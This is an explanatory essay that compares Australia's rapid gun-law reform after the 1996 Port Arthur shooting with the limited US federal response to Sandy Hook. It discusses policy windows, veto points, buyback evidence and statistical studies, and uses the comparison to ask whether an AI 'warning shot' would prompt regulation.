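# Port Arthur, Sandy Hook and whether an AI disaster would bring regulation

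## How the Port Arthur shooting changed Australian law

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site and tourist attraction in Tasmania, Australia. Twelve days later Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed on some of the strictest gun laws in the world. In the United States, the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School led to almost no change to federal gun law. People who debate AI compare the two cases to ask whether one AI disaster would bring decisive regulation or leave the law much as it was.

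In that debate, a warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of the worst outcome, that could move people to act against larger risks. Some writers use the term only for events that do move people to act. Political scientists use "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that puts a problem on the public agenda, and "policy window" for the short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. Port Arthur was a focusing event, but so were several earlier Australian shootings that no national law followed.

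### Gun law before 1996

Under Australia's constitution, the states and territories make the laws on owning and using guns, while the federal government (the Commonwealth) controls imports. State laws therefore varied, as Alpers and Ghazarian (2019) describe in *The 'perfect storm' of gun control*. Some states did not require owners to register most firearms, and some allowed semi-automatic rifles, which reload themselves and fire one round at each pull of the trigger. A buyer could get a rifle in one state and take it home to another that banned it, leaving no record. In *The campaign for gun control*, a chapter of his history of the period, Simon Chapman, a public health researcher and a leader of the gun control movement, recounts how a television journalist with no shooter's licence went to Tasmania in 1995, bought two military-style semi-automatics through newspaper advertisements and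 handed them to the police on camera.

Politicians had tried to introduce national gun laws before Port Arthur. In 1987 gunmen in Melbourne killed seven people in Hoddle Street in August and eight in Queen Street in December. The prime minister, Bob Hawke, called a national gun summit for 22 December, but it failed, mainly because Tasmania and Queensland would not join a national scheme. Barrie Unsworth, the premier of New South Wales, walked out, saying that it would take "a massacre in Tasmania" to bring gun law reform. A National Committee on Violence recommended uniform laws in 1990, but governments did not enact them. After another mass shooting, in a Sydney shopping centre in August 1991, Hawke told a television interviewer that he had no constitutional power to pass such laws and could only press the states to act.

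The states had made piecemeal changes before Port Arthur. Victoria restricted semi-automatics after the 1987 killings, and Queensland began licensing owners of rifles and shotguns in 1990. In 1991 Tasmania's parliament gave its police minister the power to ban rapid-fire centre-fire weapons, but no minister used it until a week after the shooting.

Fear of the gun lobby held others back. Unsworth's Labor government tightened the law in New South Wales and then lost the 1988 election heavily, and the state party concluded that gun control loses votes. Chapman cites an analyst who thought the issue could have affected at most five of the 20 seats Labor lost, but the party continued to treat the subject as untouchable. By early 1996, police ministers had discussed gun control at 20 of their 29 meetings since 1980 without agreeing on a national scheme.

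### Twelve days

Tasmania's premier, Tony Rundle, phoned the prime minister, John Howard, with the news, and Howard held a first meeting in Canberra that night, according to SBS's *How Howard changed Australia's gun laws*. The next day Howard announced that he would seek a ban on self-loading weapons. Tasmania was one of the two states that had blocked the 1987 summit, but that same day a Tasmanian senator told the federal cabinet that the state's Liberal government, its Labor opposition and the Greens had all agreed to ban military-style semi-automatics and register every gun. The federal government also brought a police ministers' meeting forward from July to 10 May.

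Howard's office asked Daryl Smeaton, an official who had served on the police ministers' working party on uniform gun laws, to design the policy. Smeaton and the prime minister's staff spent a day and a half on the options and drew the proposals directly from the working party's existing document. Three days after the shooting, Howard visited Port Arthur with the leaders of the Labor opposition and the Australian Democrats, a small party that often held the balance of power in the Senate. The cabinet discussed the plan just over a week after the shooting, and no minister opposed it.

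On 10 May the police ministers met for more than seven hours and changed the federal draft. At a press conference that evening, Howard explained that they had added pump-action shotguns to the ban and had allowed a farmer to own a low-powered semi-automatic rifle if the police accepted that no other weapon or method would do the job (*Transcript of the Prime Minister the Hon John Howard MP Press Conference*, 1996). He said nobody would have thought such an agreement achievable "even a few days ago".

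The governments' agreement, known as the National Firearms Agreement (NFA), had no legal force of its own, so each state and territory still had to change its law. According to Alpers and Ghazarian, Queensland, Western Australia and the Northern Territory held out until late July. All eight states and territories had started buying back guns by January 1997, and by 1 October 1997 anyone in Australia who kept a prohibited weapon faced heavy fines or prison.

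### What the agreement required

The resolutions, in the Australasian Police Ministers' Council's *Special Firearms Meeting* (1996), run to 15 pages. Their main terms were these:

- Governments would ban the sale, ownership and use of semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and of pump-action shotguns. The military, the police and a few licensed occupational shooters were exempt. A farmer who proved a need could have one rifle and one shotgun of the less powerful kinds, with magazines of at most ten and five rounds.
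- Every applicant for a licence had to show a "genuine reason" for owning a gun, such as membership of an approved shooting club, hunting with a landowner's permission, farm work or collecting. Personal protection did not count.
- States would register all firearms and link their registers through a national police database.
- Applicants had to be at least 18, pass a test of fitness and take a safety course. They would wait at least 28 days for a licence, and at least 28 days again for the separate permit that each gun required.
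- Owners had to lock up their guns and keep ammunition in a separate locked container. For handguns and the restricted types of long gun, only a steel safe bolted to the building would do.
- Only licensed dealers could conduct sales.
- Owners of newly banned guns had a 12-month amnesty in which to surrender them for compensation, at the gun's value in March 1996. Severe penalties would follow.

Owners had to hand in banned guns under the buyback, unlike in the voluntary amnesties that states had run before. The Commonwealth paid for the scheme by raising the Medicare levy, a tax on income that helps fund health care, by 0.2 percentage points for one year. The buyback ran in most states from 1 October 1996 to 30 September 1997. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) gives a total of about 640,000 guns, while Alpers and Ghazarian give 659,940.

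The government budgeted A$500 million and set out to raise that sum, which many accounts give as the cost. When the auditors reported in December 1997, owners had received about A$304 million in compensation, and the states had received about another A$57 million to run the scheme. Dealers' claims for lost business were still outstanding.

The speed of the reform caused administrative problems. Officials had not expected people to hand in weapons that were already illegal, and they told the states, without legal authority, that the Commonwealth would pay for those too. The Northern Territory bought 22 aircraft cannon for A$460,000. The auditors found at least A$7.5 million in payments that the original Act did not cover, and parliament had to pass a second Act to cover them.

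### Why it passed

Public opinion only partly explains the change in the law, because a majority already supported banning semi-automatic guns years before Port Arthur made the issue more urgent. A poll in August 1991 found about 90 per cent support for a ban in Sydney and Melbourne. In a poll of 2,058 people taken on 3 to 5 May 1996, 90 per cent supported a ban on all automatic and semi-automatic guns. Support was 86 per cent in Queensland and 88 per cent among rural respondents.

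A proposal was also ready. The audit office found that ministers had discussed most of the measures in 1987, 1990 and 1991. Howard later told Alpers and Ghazarian that it took about five minutes to see what the response should be. That was possible because other people had spent a decade working it out. The federal offer to compensate gun owners, backed by about A$500 million, was a large new element in 1996.

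Outside government, the Coalition for Gun Control had prepared for such a shooting. Rebecca Peters, a journalist who began studying law in 1991, wrote a thesis on the gun laws of New South Wales and reviewed the coalition's resources and priorities. According to the University of Sydney's *Port Arthur and the battle for tougher gun laws* (2021), the campaigners then compared the laws of every state, wrote a short list of demands that reporters could easily repeat, and approached any organisation that might care, including medical associations, churches and the police unions. By April 1996, about 350 groups were ready to speak in support. After the Central Coast massacre of 1992, the coalition had also planned what to do after the next mass shooting. Peters thinks this groundwork helped to prevent another inquiry, which had been the usual response to the issue.

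Much of this history comes from people who took part in it, and they have reason to rate the campaign highly. Chapman (1998), in *Over Our Dead Bodies*, argues that reform after a massacre "is not inevitable" and depends on sustained advocacy beforehand. The Sporting Shooters' Association of Australia (SSAA), the country's main gun owners' group, opposed the laws but partly agrees with this history. SSAA's *How Howard fast-tracked the NFA* traces uniform laws back to the National Committee on Violence and blames Tasmania and Queensland for the stall. The association believes the process would otherwise have continued in small steps, with more say for shooters.

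Howard was in an unusually strong position. His coalition of the Liberal Party and the rural National Party had won 94 of the 148 seats in the House of Representatives in March. He had been in office for 57 days when he announced his plans, so the next election was far off. His side of politics also governed most of the states. The coalition held nearly every rural seat, so the voters who would resent the laws most were largely its own, and Labor chose not to court them. Chapman had observed that the gun lobby in New South Wales drew its strength from playing one party off against the other, which it could not do once the parties were united. The coalition lacked a majority in the Senate, so the other parties' support was also useful for funding the buyback.

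The Commonwealth still had no power to make gun laws. It had banned imports of military-style rapid-fire weapons in 1991, as the National Museum of Australia notes, but many remained in circulation. Howard could offer the states money and threaten a national referendum to transfer power over guns to the Commonwealth. In a 2013 article, reprinted in BMJ's *Gun control lessons from Australia* (2013), Howard wrote that the referendum would have passed and that every state government knew it. The referendum was never needed. With polls at 90 per cent, the threat was believable, and the holdouts would have had to defend their position to their own voters.

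Chance helped change the law. Peters points out that the dead and injured came from every state, so the whole country felt the loss. Six weeks earlier, a gunman had killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland, and Australian newspapers had covered it heavily. The location of the Port Arthur shooting also mattered, because a massacre of the same size in Melbourne might not have changed the position Tasmania's politicians held in 1987.

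Port Arthur shows that a disaster can break a long deadlock when a plan is ready and someone has both the will and the means to push it past those who can block it. One success cannot show how often this happens, or which of these conditions were necessary, since all of them were present. Chapman lists other shootings that hastened reform, in Britain, Canada and the United States, but a list of disasters that led to new laws leaves out the ones that did not. Australia had several of those. Alpers and Ghazarian count 14 mass shootings, with 117 deaths, in the 15 years before the reform.

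### Opposition and electoral cost

Gun owners objected that the laws punished them for one man's crime. Ted Drane of the SSAA told ABC television that he had owned his .22 self-loading rifle for 36 years and could not see how it had suddenly become a danger to the public. Others said the problem was criminals and the mentally ill, and proposed registers of people barred from owning guns. Gun control campaigners responded with a study of 1,393 homicide offenders in New South Wales, which Chapman cites in *The gun lobby's arguments … and the responses*. Only 16 per cent had a known mental disorder and 17 per cent a record of violent crime, so a register would have missed most of them.

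The SSAA also complained that nobody had consulted shooters, and it had a point about the drafting. The resolutions made no provision for supervised shooters under 18 and, read literally, limited sporting licences to Olympic-style events. Cabinet moved to correct the rule on young shooters but would not give way on the banned guns. Some owners hoped to keep their shotguns by crimping the magazine so that it held only two rounds. Army armourers found that a specially made tool could undo the crimp, and the government refused to allow it.

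Three weeks after the agreement, about 60,000 people marched against the laws in Melbourne, according to a police estimate. Howard wore a bulletproof vest to address one rural meeting. Protesters in Queensland burned an effigy of Tim Fischer, the deputy prime minister and leader of the National Party. Fischer had promised Howard that he would deal with rural voters, and he spent months trying to explain the policy to them.

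The gun laws lost the National Party support. Pauline Hanson, whom the Liberals had dropped as a candidate before the 1996 election, founded the One Nation party in 1997 and campaigned to relax the laws. At the Queensland election of June 1998, One Nation took 22.67 per cent of the vote and 11 seats, five of them from the Nationals, according to *Queensland 1998 State Election Results* (1998). The state's coalition government, whose premier, Rob Borbidge, had backed Howard on guns, lost office. Guns were not the only reason. One Nation also campaigned against immigration and foreign investment, and it took six of its seats from Labor. The Liberals lost seats in Brisbane after they recommended One Nation to their voters as a later preference. At the federal election that year, One Nation won 8.43 per cent of the vote. Howard has called discontent over the gun laws a "subsidiary and quite important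 reason" for the party's rise. He remained prime minister until 2007.

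## Why Sandy Hook brought little federal change

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. The United States shared several of the conditions that had helped Howard. President Barack Obama had won re-election the month before and pressed for new gun laws. More than 90 per cent of Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, according to WHYY's *Toomey background check amendment fails in Senate*. Congress also had a plan it could reuse, its 1994 ban on many "assault weapons", which it had let lapse in 2004. The term usually means semi-automatic rifles such as the AR-15, with features like a detachable magazine and a pistol grip. Even so, in April 2013 the Senate rejected every major gun restriction it voted on.

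### The Senate votes

The main proposal was an amendment by Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Patrick Toomey, a Republican from Pennsylvania. Federal law already required licensed dealers to run a background check on every buyer. The amendment would have extended checks to gun shows and internet sales but exempted other private sales made in person, as The Washington Times (2013) reported. It included no ban, licence or register, so it required far less of gun owners than the National Firearms Agreement had.

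On 17 April the Senate voted 54 to 46 in favour of the amendment, but it failed because it needed 60 votes. Senate rules let a minority hold up a bill by refusing to end debate (a filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to move on. Because opponents were threatening a filibuster, the Senate's leaders had agreed to apply the same threshold to the amendment itself, according to The Washington Informer (2013).

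ProPublica's roll call shows that 41 of 45 Republicans and five of 53 Democrats voted no. Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) explains that one of the five, majority leader Harry Reid, supported the amendment but switched his vote so that he could bring it back later. The other four came from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota, all states Obama lost in 2012. If all five had voted yes, the total would have been 59, and the sponsors would still have needed another Republican.

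A new ban on assault weapons did much worse, losing by 40 votes to 60, and a limit on magazine size got 46 votes. The Senate also voted on a proposal from gun rights supporters to make states honour concealed-carry permits from other states. Four months after Sandy Hook, a majority of senators voted to loosen gun law in this way. The proposal won 57 votes, three more than background checks, but it also fell short of the 60 it needed.

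### Veto points, gun owners and parties

A veto point is a stage in lawmaking at which a minority or a single body can stop a proposal. The decisive one in 2013 was the Senate. Every state has two senators whatever its population, which strengthened the opposition by giving extra weight to rural states where many people own guns. A bill that passed the Senate would then have gone to the House of Representatives, where Republicans held the majority and their leaders decided which bills came to a vote. If it had become law, opponents could have challenged it in court, and a later administration could have rewritten the rules for applying it.

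The Second Amendment to the US constitution protects a right to "keep and bear arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that individuals have a right to keep a handgun at home, but said that governments could set conditions on commercial sales. The legal case against background checks was therefore weak, but the amendment was still an important reason for voting no. Roger Wicker, a Republican senator from Mississippi, said in *Wicker Opposes Expanded Background Checks* (2013) that he would not support any attempt to "infringe or undermine" it.

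Organised gun owners gave senators a more practical reason to oppose the background check amendment. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun rights group, said it would have criminalised "certain private transfers of firearms between honest citizens" (quoted in Clabough, 2013). Toomey said that outside groups had misrepresented the bill. Obama blamed senators' fear that a "vocal minority of gun owners" would punish them at the next election, according to The Battalion's *US Senate rejects background check amendment* (2013). *Defeat of Toomey-Manchin* (Hudak, 2013) similarly argued that 45 senators had put interest groups ahead of the other 90 per cent of the public.

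Obama and Hudak were both on the losing side, but events in Colorado suggest the fear was reasonable. The state's Democratic legislature passed background checks and a magazine limit in March 2013. In September, voters in two districts removed state senators who had supported the laws, in the first successful recalls of legislators in Colorado's history. A poll gives the same weight to a voter who mildly favours background checks and one who would campaign against a senator for supporting them.

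The proposal to widen background checks also would not have stopped the gunman, who used weapons that his mother had bought legally. A ban on assault weapons addressed the shooting more directly, as the Australian ban had addressed Port Arthur, but it had much less public support.

Senate rules alone cannot explain the result, because the Senate also had a filibuster in 1994, when it passed the original assault weapons ban with votes from both parties. By 2013 the parties were divided over gun control. In Australia, the major parties had united behind stricter gun laws within days of the Port Arthur shooting.

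### What did change after Sandy Hook

Congress did little after Sandy Hook, but several states tightened their gun laws. New York passed its SAFE Act on 15 January 2013, a month after the shooting. The act widened the state's ban on assault weapons and required checks on private sales. Connecticut followed in April, adding more than 100 models to its own ban and limiting new magazines to ten rounds. Maryland's governor proposed an assault weapons ban within a month of the shooting, and it became law that spring.

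Li (2026), in *Leave Assault Weapons to the States?*, an article for the gun control group Everytown, counts six states that have enacted assault weapon bans since 2012 and five that have updated theirs. Eleven states now have a ban, including Virginia since 2026, and more than a third of Americans live in one of them. But these laws do not apply in the other states, and police cannot easily stop people from bringing guns across state borders, a problem Australia also had before 1996.

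A shooting in Las Vegas in October 2017 led to a federal change that did not need Congress. The gunman killed 58 people that night using bump stocks, devices that harness a rifle's recoil so that it fires almost as fast as a machine gun. In December 2018 the Trump administration reclassified bump stocks as machine guns, which federal law already banned. The Supreme Court overturned the rule in June 2024, in *Garland v. Cargill*, holding by six votes to three that bump stocks did not meet Congress's definition of a machine gun. The decision did not rest on the Second Amendment, so Congress could still ban the devices.

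Congress did act in 2022. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after a racist attack at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. A month later Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, its first significant gun control law in decades (Ramirez Uribe, 2022, *Congress passes historic bipartisan gun legislation*). Fifteen Republican senators voted for it, including John Cornyn of Texas, who had led his party's side of the negotiations. The Act banned no weapons, but it added juvenile records to the checks on buyers under 21, gave states money for programmes such as court orders to remove guns from dangerous people, and widened the definition of a dealer who needs a licence.

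### Federal law in late 2026

The 2022 Act is still in force, but the second Trump administration is reversing some of the rules that put it into practice. In April 2026 the federal firearms agency, ATF (2026), announced 34 proposed and final rules to reduce burdens on gun owners and businesses. One would remove the detailed rules on who counts as a dealer. ATF argues that these have not had the expected effect on licence applications or enforcement. Another would narrow who the law treats as mentally unfit to own a gun. The agency acknowledged that the added risk might range from minimal to "potential mass casualty events", according to Axios' *Trump admin's 2A "tsunami" rolls back gun regulations* (2026).

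There is little pressure in Congress for new gun restrictions. In *Democrats Concede Gun Control Is No Longer Their Top Issue*, Kalra (2026) cites strong Republican opposition and apathy towards repeated shootings.

The courts may now undo part of what the states did. On 23 June 2022, the day the Senate passed the post-Uvalde law, the Supreme Court ruled in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* that gun laws must fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. Opponents of state bans have used that test ever since. On 2 December 2026 the Court heard challenges to Connecticut's ban, including the expansion that followed Sandy Hook, and to a similar ban in Cook County, Illinois. According to NPR's *In Supreme Court gun case arguments, no slam dunk for either side* (2026), the conservative majority seemed inclined to rule against the bans, although two of its members had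 doubts. A decision is due by summer 2027.

Much of the argument concerned whether AR-15s are "in common use", a phrase from *Heller*. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Cert Alert* (2026) quotes a 2025 statement in which Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Americans own 20 to 30 million AR-15s and that 41 states allow them. Li points out that most of those rifles date from the past 15 years, well after the federal ban lapsed. Cruise's *The Supreme Court Heard the AR-15 Case* (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan objected that the challengers' test would make a weapon's constitutional status depend on how quickly governments act. If the Court accepts the test, a legislature that delays banning a weapon could lose the power to do so because people have bought it in the meantime.

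### Hungerford, Dunblane and Christchurch

Britain and New Zealand also changed their gun laws after mass shootings. In August 1987 a gunman killed 16 people in Hungerford, England. Fifteen months later, the Firearms (Amendment) Act 1988 became law and banned most semi-automatic rifles. Handguns stayed legal, although the gunman had also used one.

The Dunblane gunman owned his handguns legally. John Major's Conservative government waited for a public inquiry, which reported in October. It then banned all handguns above .22 calibre, which went further than the inquiry had recommended. Labour won the 1997 election and extended the ban to .22 handguns that November.

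New Zealand moved much faster. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Jacinda Ardern, the prime minister, announced a ban on most semi-automatic weapons six days later, and on 10 April parliament passed it by 119 votes to one.

| Shooting | National response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Hungerford, August 1987 | Ban on most semi-automatic rifles | 15 months |
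| Dunblane, March 1996 | Ban on larger-calibre handguns, later extended to .22s | 11 months, then 20 months |
| Port Arthur, April 1996 | Agreement on bans, licensing, registration and a buyback | 12 days for the agreement, longer for the state laws |
| Sandy Hook, December 2012 | No major law | – |
| Las Vegas, October 2017 | Rule against bump stocks, overturned in 2024 | 14 months |
| Christchurch, March 2019 | Ban on most semi-automatic weapons | 26 days |
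| Uvalde, May 2022 | Wider checks on young buyers and grants to states | 32 days |

The post-Uvalde law took about as long as New Zealand's ban and far less time than either British reform. So Congress can act quickly after a shooting, but it has done so only with much milder measures.

Political institutions partly explain why Sandy Hook brought little federal change. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law it wants. New Zealand's parliament has a single chamber, and courts in both countries lack the power to strike down an Act of parliament. This explanation fits Australia less well, because its states could block a national scheme and had done so before.

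Yet the same institutions have produced very different responses. A gunman killed 12 people in Cumbria, England, in June 2010, and no major change in the law followed. After a gunman killed 13 people at Aramoana in 1990, New Zealand tightened its licensing but did not ban semi-automatics. An official review by Thomas Thorp, a retired judge, recommended a ban on military-style weapons in 1997, but governments did not act on that recommendation for 22 years.

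The number of guns in private hands may also explain the difference. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated that in 2017 civilians owned about 120 guns for every 100 people in the United States, 26 in New Zealand, 15 in Australia and five in England and Wales. This fits the American failure but not the other cases, since New Zealand acted much faster than Britain despite having more guns per person. The number of guns probably matters more for what a government can attempt. Australia bought back about 640,000 guns, while Kavanaugh estimated that Americans own at least 30 times that many AR-15s alone.

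Having a proposal ready seems to affect how quickly a law passes more than whether it passes. Australian officials could copy an existing document, while the British government waited months for an inquiry and still passed a ban. American campaigners had the text of the 1994 assault weapons ban but failed to get a new ban through Congress.

Leadership is harder to judge, because people tend to credit it after a success. Obama campaigned hard for new laws, but he could not offer Republican senators protection from their own voters. Howard and Major led the parties that rural gun owners mostly supported. New Zealand's main conservative party voted for the ban while in opposition, and Republicans helped to write the 2022 Act. In each of these successes, the party with most to fear from gun owners agreed to the change. This is close to saying only that bills pass when the people who could block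 them vote in favour. It would be more useful to know why those people agree, but there are too few cases to tell.

The choice of cases is also a problem, as it was with Chapman's list of reforms. Port Arthur, Dunblane and Christchurch are famous partly because the law changed afterwards, while few people abroad remember Aramoana or Cumbria. A fairer test would count every shooting above a certain size, whether or not the law changed afterwards.

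### What happened after 169 shootings

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, ran such a test for the American states. They identified 169 mass shootings between 1989 and 2014 in which at least four people died, leaving out gang violence, other crime and most family killings. They then collected all 20,409 gun bills that state legislatures considered from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. Eight coders who did not know the study's purpose read summaries of the laws and marked whether each tightened or loosened gun control.

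The researchers compared the change in a state after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Their model for the expected number of bills or laws y in state s and year t was:

E[y(s,t)] = exp(α(s) + λ(t) + δ(s)·t + β·Shoot(s,t−1) + γ·X(s,t))

α captures lasting differences between states, λ captures whatever affects the whole country in a given year, δ allows each state its own trend, and X covers factors such as unemployment and party control. Shoot indicates whether the state had a mass shooting in the previous year, and β measures the effect of one. The method works only if the timing of shootings is close to random. To test this, the researchers checked 32 other variables and found that only unemployment predicted shootings. They also ran the model 1,000 times with invented shootings and found no sign that it detects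 effects where there are none.

After a mass shooting, the number of bills introduced rose by about 15 per cent, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Publicity seems to have driven much of the response. Each hour of gun-related coverage on the national evening news was associated with a further 13 per cent rise in bills. The researchers roughly estimate that it took 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting.

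Luca and colleagues found that in states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws passed to loosen gun control more than doubled in the year after a shooting. They found no significant change in such laws where Democrats were in control, and no significant rise in laws tightening gun control under either party.

A disaster can therefore strengthen the side that already holds power, even when the other side expects to benefit. Shootings put guns on the agenda, and each legislature then applied the remedy its majority already believed in. Many Republicans think armed citizens stop attackers. After a shooting at Santa Fe High School in 2018, for example, Texas expanded a scheme that trains school staff to carry guns. Gun rights supporters were also better organised. According to research that Luca and colleagues cite, gun control groups had less than a tenth of the NRA's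 membership. Gun ownership, estimated from the share of suicides involving guns, did not explain which states responded.

Public reactions can divide in the same way. Reny, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy*, found that well-publicised shootings led to more online searches, petitions and political donations. Some rose on both sides of the gun debate, while others leaned towards gun control. Shootings that got little publicity had almost no effect.

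Republican legislatures can also tighten gun laws after a mass shooting. Three weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and allowed courts to remove guns from dangerous people. The same Act let some school staff carry guns. The NRA challenged the age limit, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

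The doubling also starts from a low base, since an average state passed a loosening law only about once in four years. The coders disagreed about nearly half of the laws, so the researchers had to leave those out when they measured the direction of change. The estimates for tightening are imprecise, and for Democratic legislatures they are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third. The analysis also misses national effects because it treats them as effects of the year, so it does not count New York's response to a shooting in Connecticut.

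The data also end in 2014, and gun control groups have grown since then. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects advocates to be "ready to promote specific policies" when future shootings happen. But more than 400 cities and towns have passed resolutions against enforcing new gun laws.

After shootings that killed ten or more people, however, laws tightening gun control increased significantly under both parties. These shootings are the most similar to Port Arthur and Sandy Hook, but the estimate is based on only 11 observations.

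## What the Australian laws achieved and how they lasted

Gun deaths in Australia fell sharply after 1996, but they had already been falling for at least 17 years, so researchers disagree about how much the National Firearms Agreement (NFA) contributed. *The effect of gun buy‐back law reform on homicides and suicides* (Duenow and Connelly, 2023) describes the question as "still largely unresolved" after several studies.

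The figures below come from *What Happens When Guns Are Taken Away* (Ramchand and Saunders, 2021), a review for the American research organisation RAND. RAND has since ended its gun policy project with a final report on American laws (RAND, 2026), so the 2021 review is still its latest on Australia.

| Deaths per 100,000 people | 1979 | 1996 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide with a gun | 3.55 | 2.14 | 0.72 |
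| Suicide by other means | 7.66 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| Homicide with a gun | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Homicide by other means | 1.39 | 1.19 | 0.80 |

To measure what the laws did, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them. If gun deaths had kept falling at their earlier pace, much of the later decline would have happened anyway. Every part of Australia changed its laws, so researchers cannot compare states with and without the reform. Most instead extend the earlier trend and check whether deaths fell below it, and the result depends on how they draw the trend. Ukert, Andreyeva and Branas (2018) applied one common method to data from before the reform and found significant "effects" in several years between 1991 and 1994, when no national law had changed.

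### Suicide

Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016), in *Association between gun law reforms and intentional firearm deaths in Australia, 1979-2013*, used official death statistics and a regression model that, in outline, looks like this:

E[deaths(t)] = population(t) · exp(a + b·t + c·After(t) + d·After(t)·(t − 1997))

The variable After is 0 up to 1996 and 1 from 1997. The term b is the trend before the laws, c measures any sudden drop or jump when they came in, and d measures any change in the trend afterwards. Gun deaths of all kinds, most of them suicides, fell by an average of 3 per cent a year before the reform and 4.9 per cent a year after it. The decline in gun suicides sped up significantly.

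But the trend in suicides and homicides without guns changed even more, from a rise of 2.1 per cent a year to a fall of 1.4 per cent a year. Gun laws cannot easily explain a fall in hangings, but a national youth suicide strategy from the same period might. Chapman and colleagues concluded that they could not determine whether the laws had caused the change in gun deaths. This admission is more credible because Chapman had campaigned for the laws.

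The sudden drop is better evidence for the laws than the change of pace. A buyback removes guns once, so it should lower deaths quickly but need not make them fall faster every year. Ramchand and Saunders report that in the same analysis gun suicides dropped immediately by about 35 per cent, with no significant sudden change in other suicides. Baker and McPhedran (2007), using a different model, predicted an average of 1.85 gun suicides per 100,000 people after 1996. The actual average was 1.22, about a third lower.

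Some people may have switched to other methods of suicide. Guns accounted for about 16 per cent of suicides in 1996, so a 35 per cent drop in gun suicides would lower the total by about 6 per cent if nobody switched. Chapman and colleagues' estimate for all suicides ranges from a 7 per cent fall to an 8 per cent rise, which is too wide to show whether people did.

Andrew Leigh, an economist who later entered federal politics and has written about AI risk, studied the buyback with Christine Neill in 2010. They compared average death rates across the states and territories in 1990–95 and 1998–2003, and found that gun deaths fell further where people had handed in more guns. The results imply that the buyback cut gun suicides by 1.9 per 100,000, from an earlier average of 2.55, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.8 to 2.9. The 1.9 estimate is hard to take literally, because the national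 rate fell by only about 1.3 in total. With only eight states and territories, one unusual case can also change the result a lot. But the comparison helps rule out a general decline in suicide as the explanation, which national trends cannot do, because a general decline would not produce larger falls where more guns were handed in.

In *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths*, Lee and Suardi (2010) searched data from 1915 to 2004 for dates at which the pattern of deaths shifted, rather than assuming a change in 1996. They concluded that the NFA had no large effect on gun homicide or suicide. One of their tests did find a break in gun suicides, with 1987 as the most likely date, but the 90 per cent interval ran from 1978 to 2001. Because the test could not distinguish 1987 from 1996, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

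Gilmour, Wattanakamolkul and Sugai (2018), in *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide*, compared gun suicides with suicides by other means and found no extra fall in gun suicides after the agreement. Among men, suicides by other means fell faster. The comparison assumes that the two would have moved together without the agreement, but they had not done so before 1996.

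The laws probably reduced gun suicides, and a third is a reasonable guess at the size of the drop. It is much less clear whether they reduced suicide overall. Bartos and colleagues (2020) compared Australia with a weighted mix of 28 other countries and found no effect on total suicides.

### Homicide

The evidence on homicide is weaker. Australia had about 70 gun homicides a year, or 0.40 per 100,000 people, too few for a moderate change to stand out. In Chapman and colleagues' 2016 analysis, the decline sped up slightly more for gun homicides than for gun suicides, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Baker and McPhedran (2015) predicted a gun homicide rate of 0.24 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 0.22.

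The kinds of guns owners handed in may also explain the difference. The buyback took in about a fifth of the country's guns, according to research cited by Ramchand and Saunders. In Victoria, nearly half of those handed in were low-powered .22-type rifles, and almost all the rest were shotguns. Shotguns accounted for most gun suicides but few homicides.

Bartos and colleagues did find an effect on homicide, with a total rate about 25 per cent lower than in their comparison countries. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of such studies, notes that the same method showed no effect on road deaths. That makes it less likely that Australia was just becoming safer in every way. However, the gap was widest in 2002, when Australian governments agreed on new handgun controls, so the 1996 laws may not be the cause.

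Women may have benefited most. The NFA denied licences to people under domestic violence orders, and McPhedran (2018) found a sudden drop in killings of women in 1998, with no similar drop for men. The decline in women's deaths then slowed. Ramchand and Saunders regard McPhedran's finding as the only convincing evidence that gun homicides changed after the agreement.

### Mass shootings

The 1996 campaign was mainly about mass shootings, where the contrast before and after the laws is greatest. Between 1979 and April 1996, Australia had 13 shootings that killed at least five victims, and it had none in the next 22 years.

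A Poisson model shows how unlikely this would be by luck. If shootings happen independently at a constant average rate, and λ is the number expected in a period, the chance of seeing exactly k is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

Thirteen shootings in about 18 years give an expected number of λ = 13 for the next 18, so the chance of none is e^(−13), or about one in 440,000. This assumes that the earlier count matches the true rate exactly, that the rate would have stayed the same without the laws, and that one shooting does not make another more likely.

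*Fatal firearm incidents before and after Australia's 1996 National Firearms Agreement* (Chapman, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a single unknown rate could explain 13 shootings in 210 months and none in the following 260. The best-fitting single rate predicts 5.8 shootings in the first period and 7.2 in the second. The actual counts are about 35,000 times (470/210)^13 more probable with a separate rate for each period. The researchers converted this ratio into a p-value of 0.0000047, or roughly one in 200,000.

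*Poisson point processes, mass shootings and clumping* (2019), a post on the statistics blog freerangestats.info, reworks the calculation using computer simulations and reports a slightly higher p-value of 0.0000069. One more shooting after the reform would raise it to about 0.0002, which is still very small.

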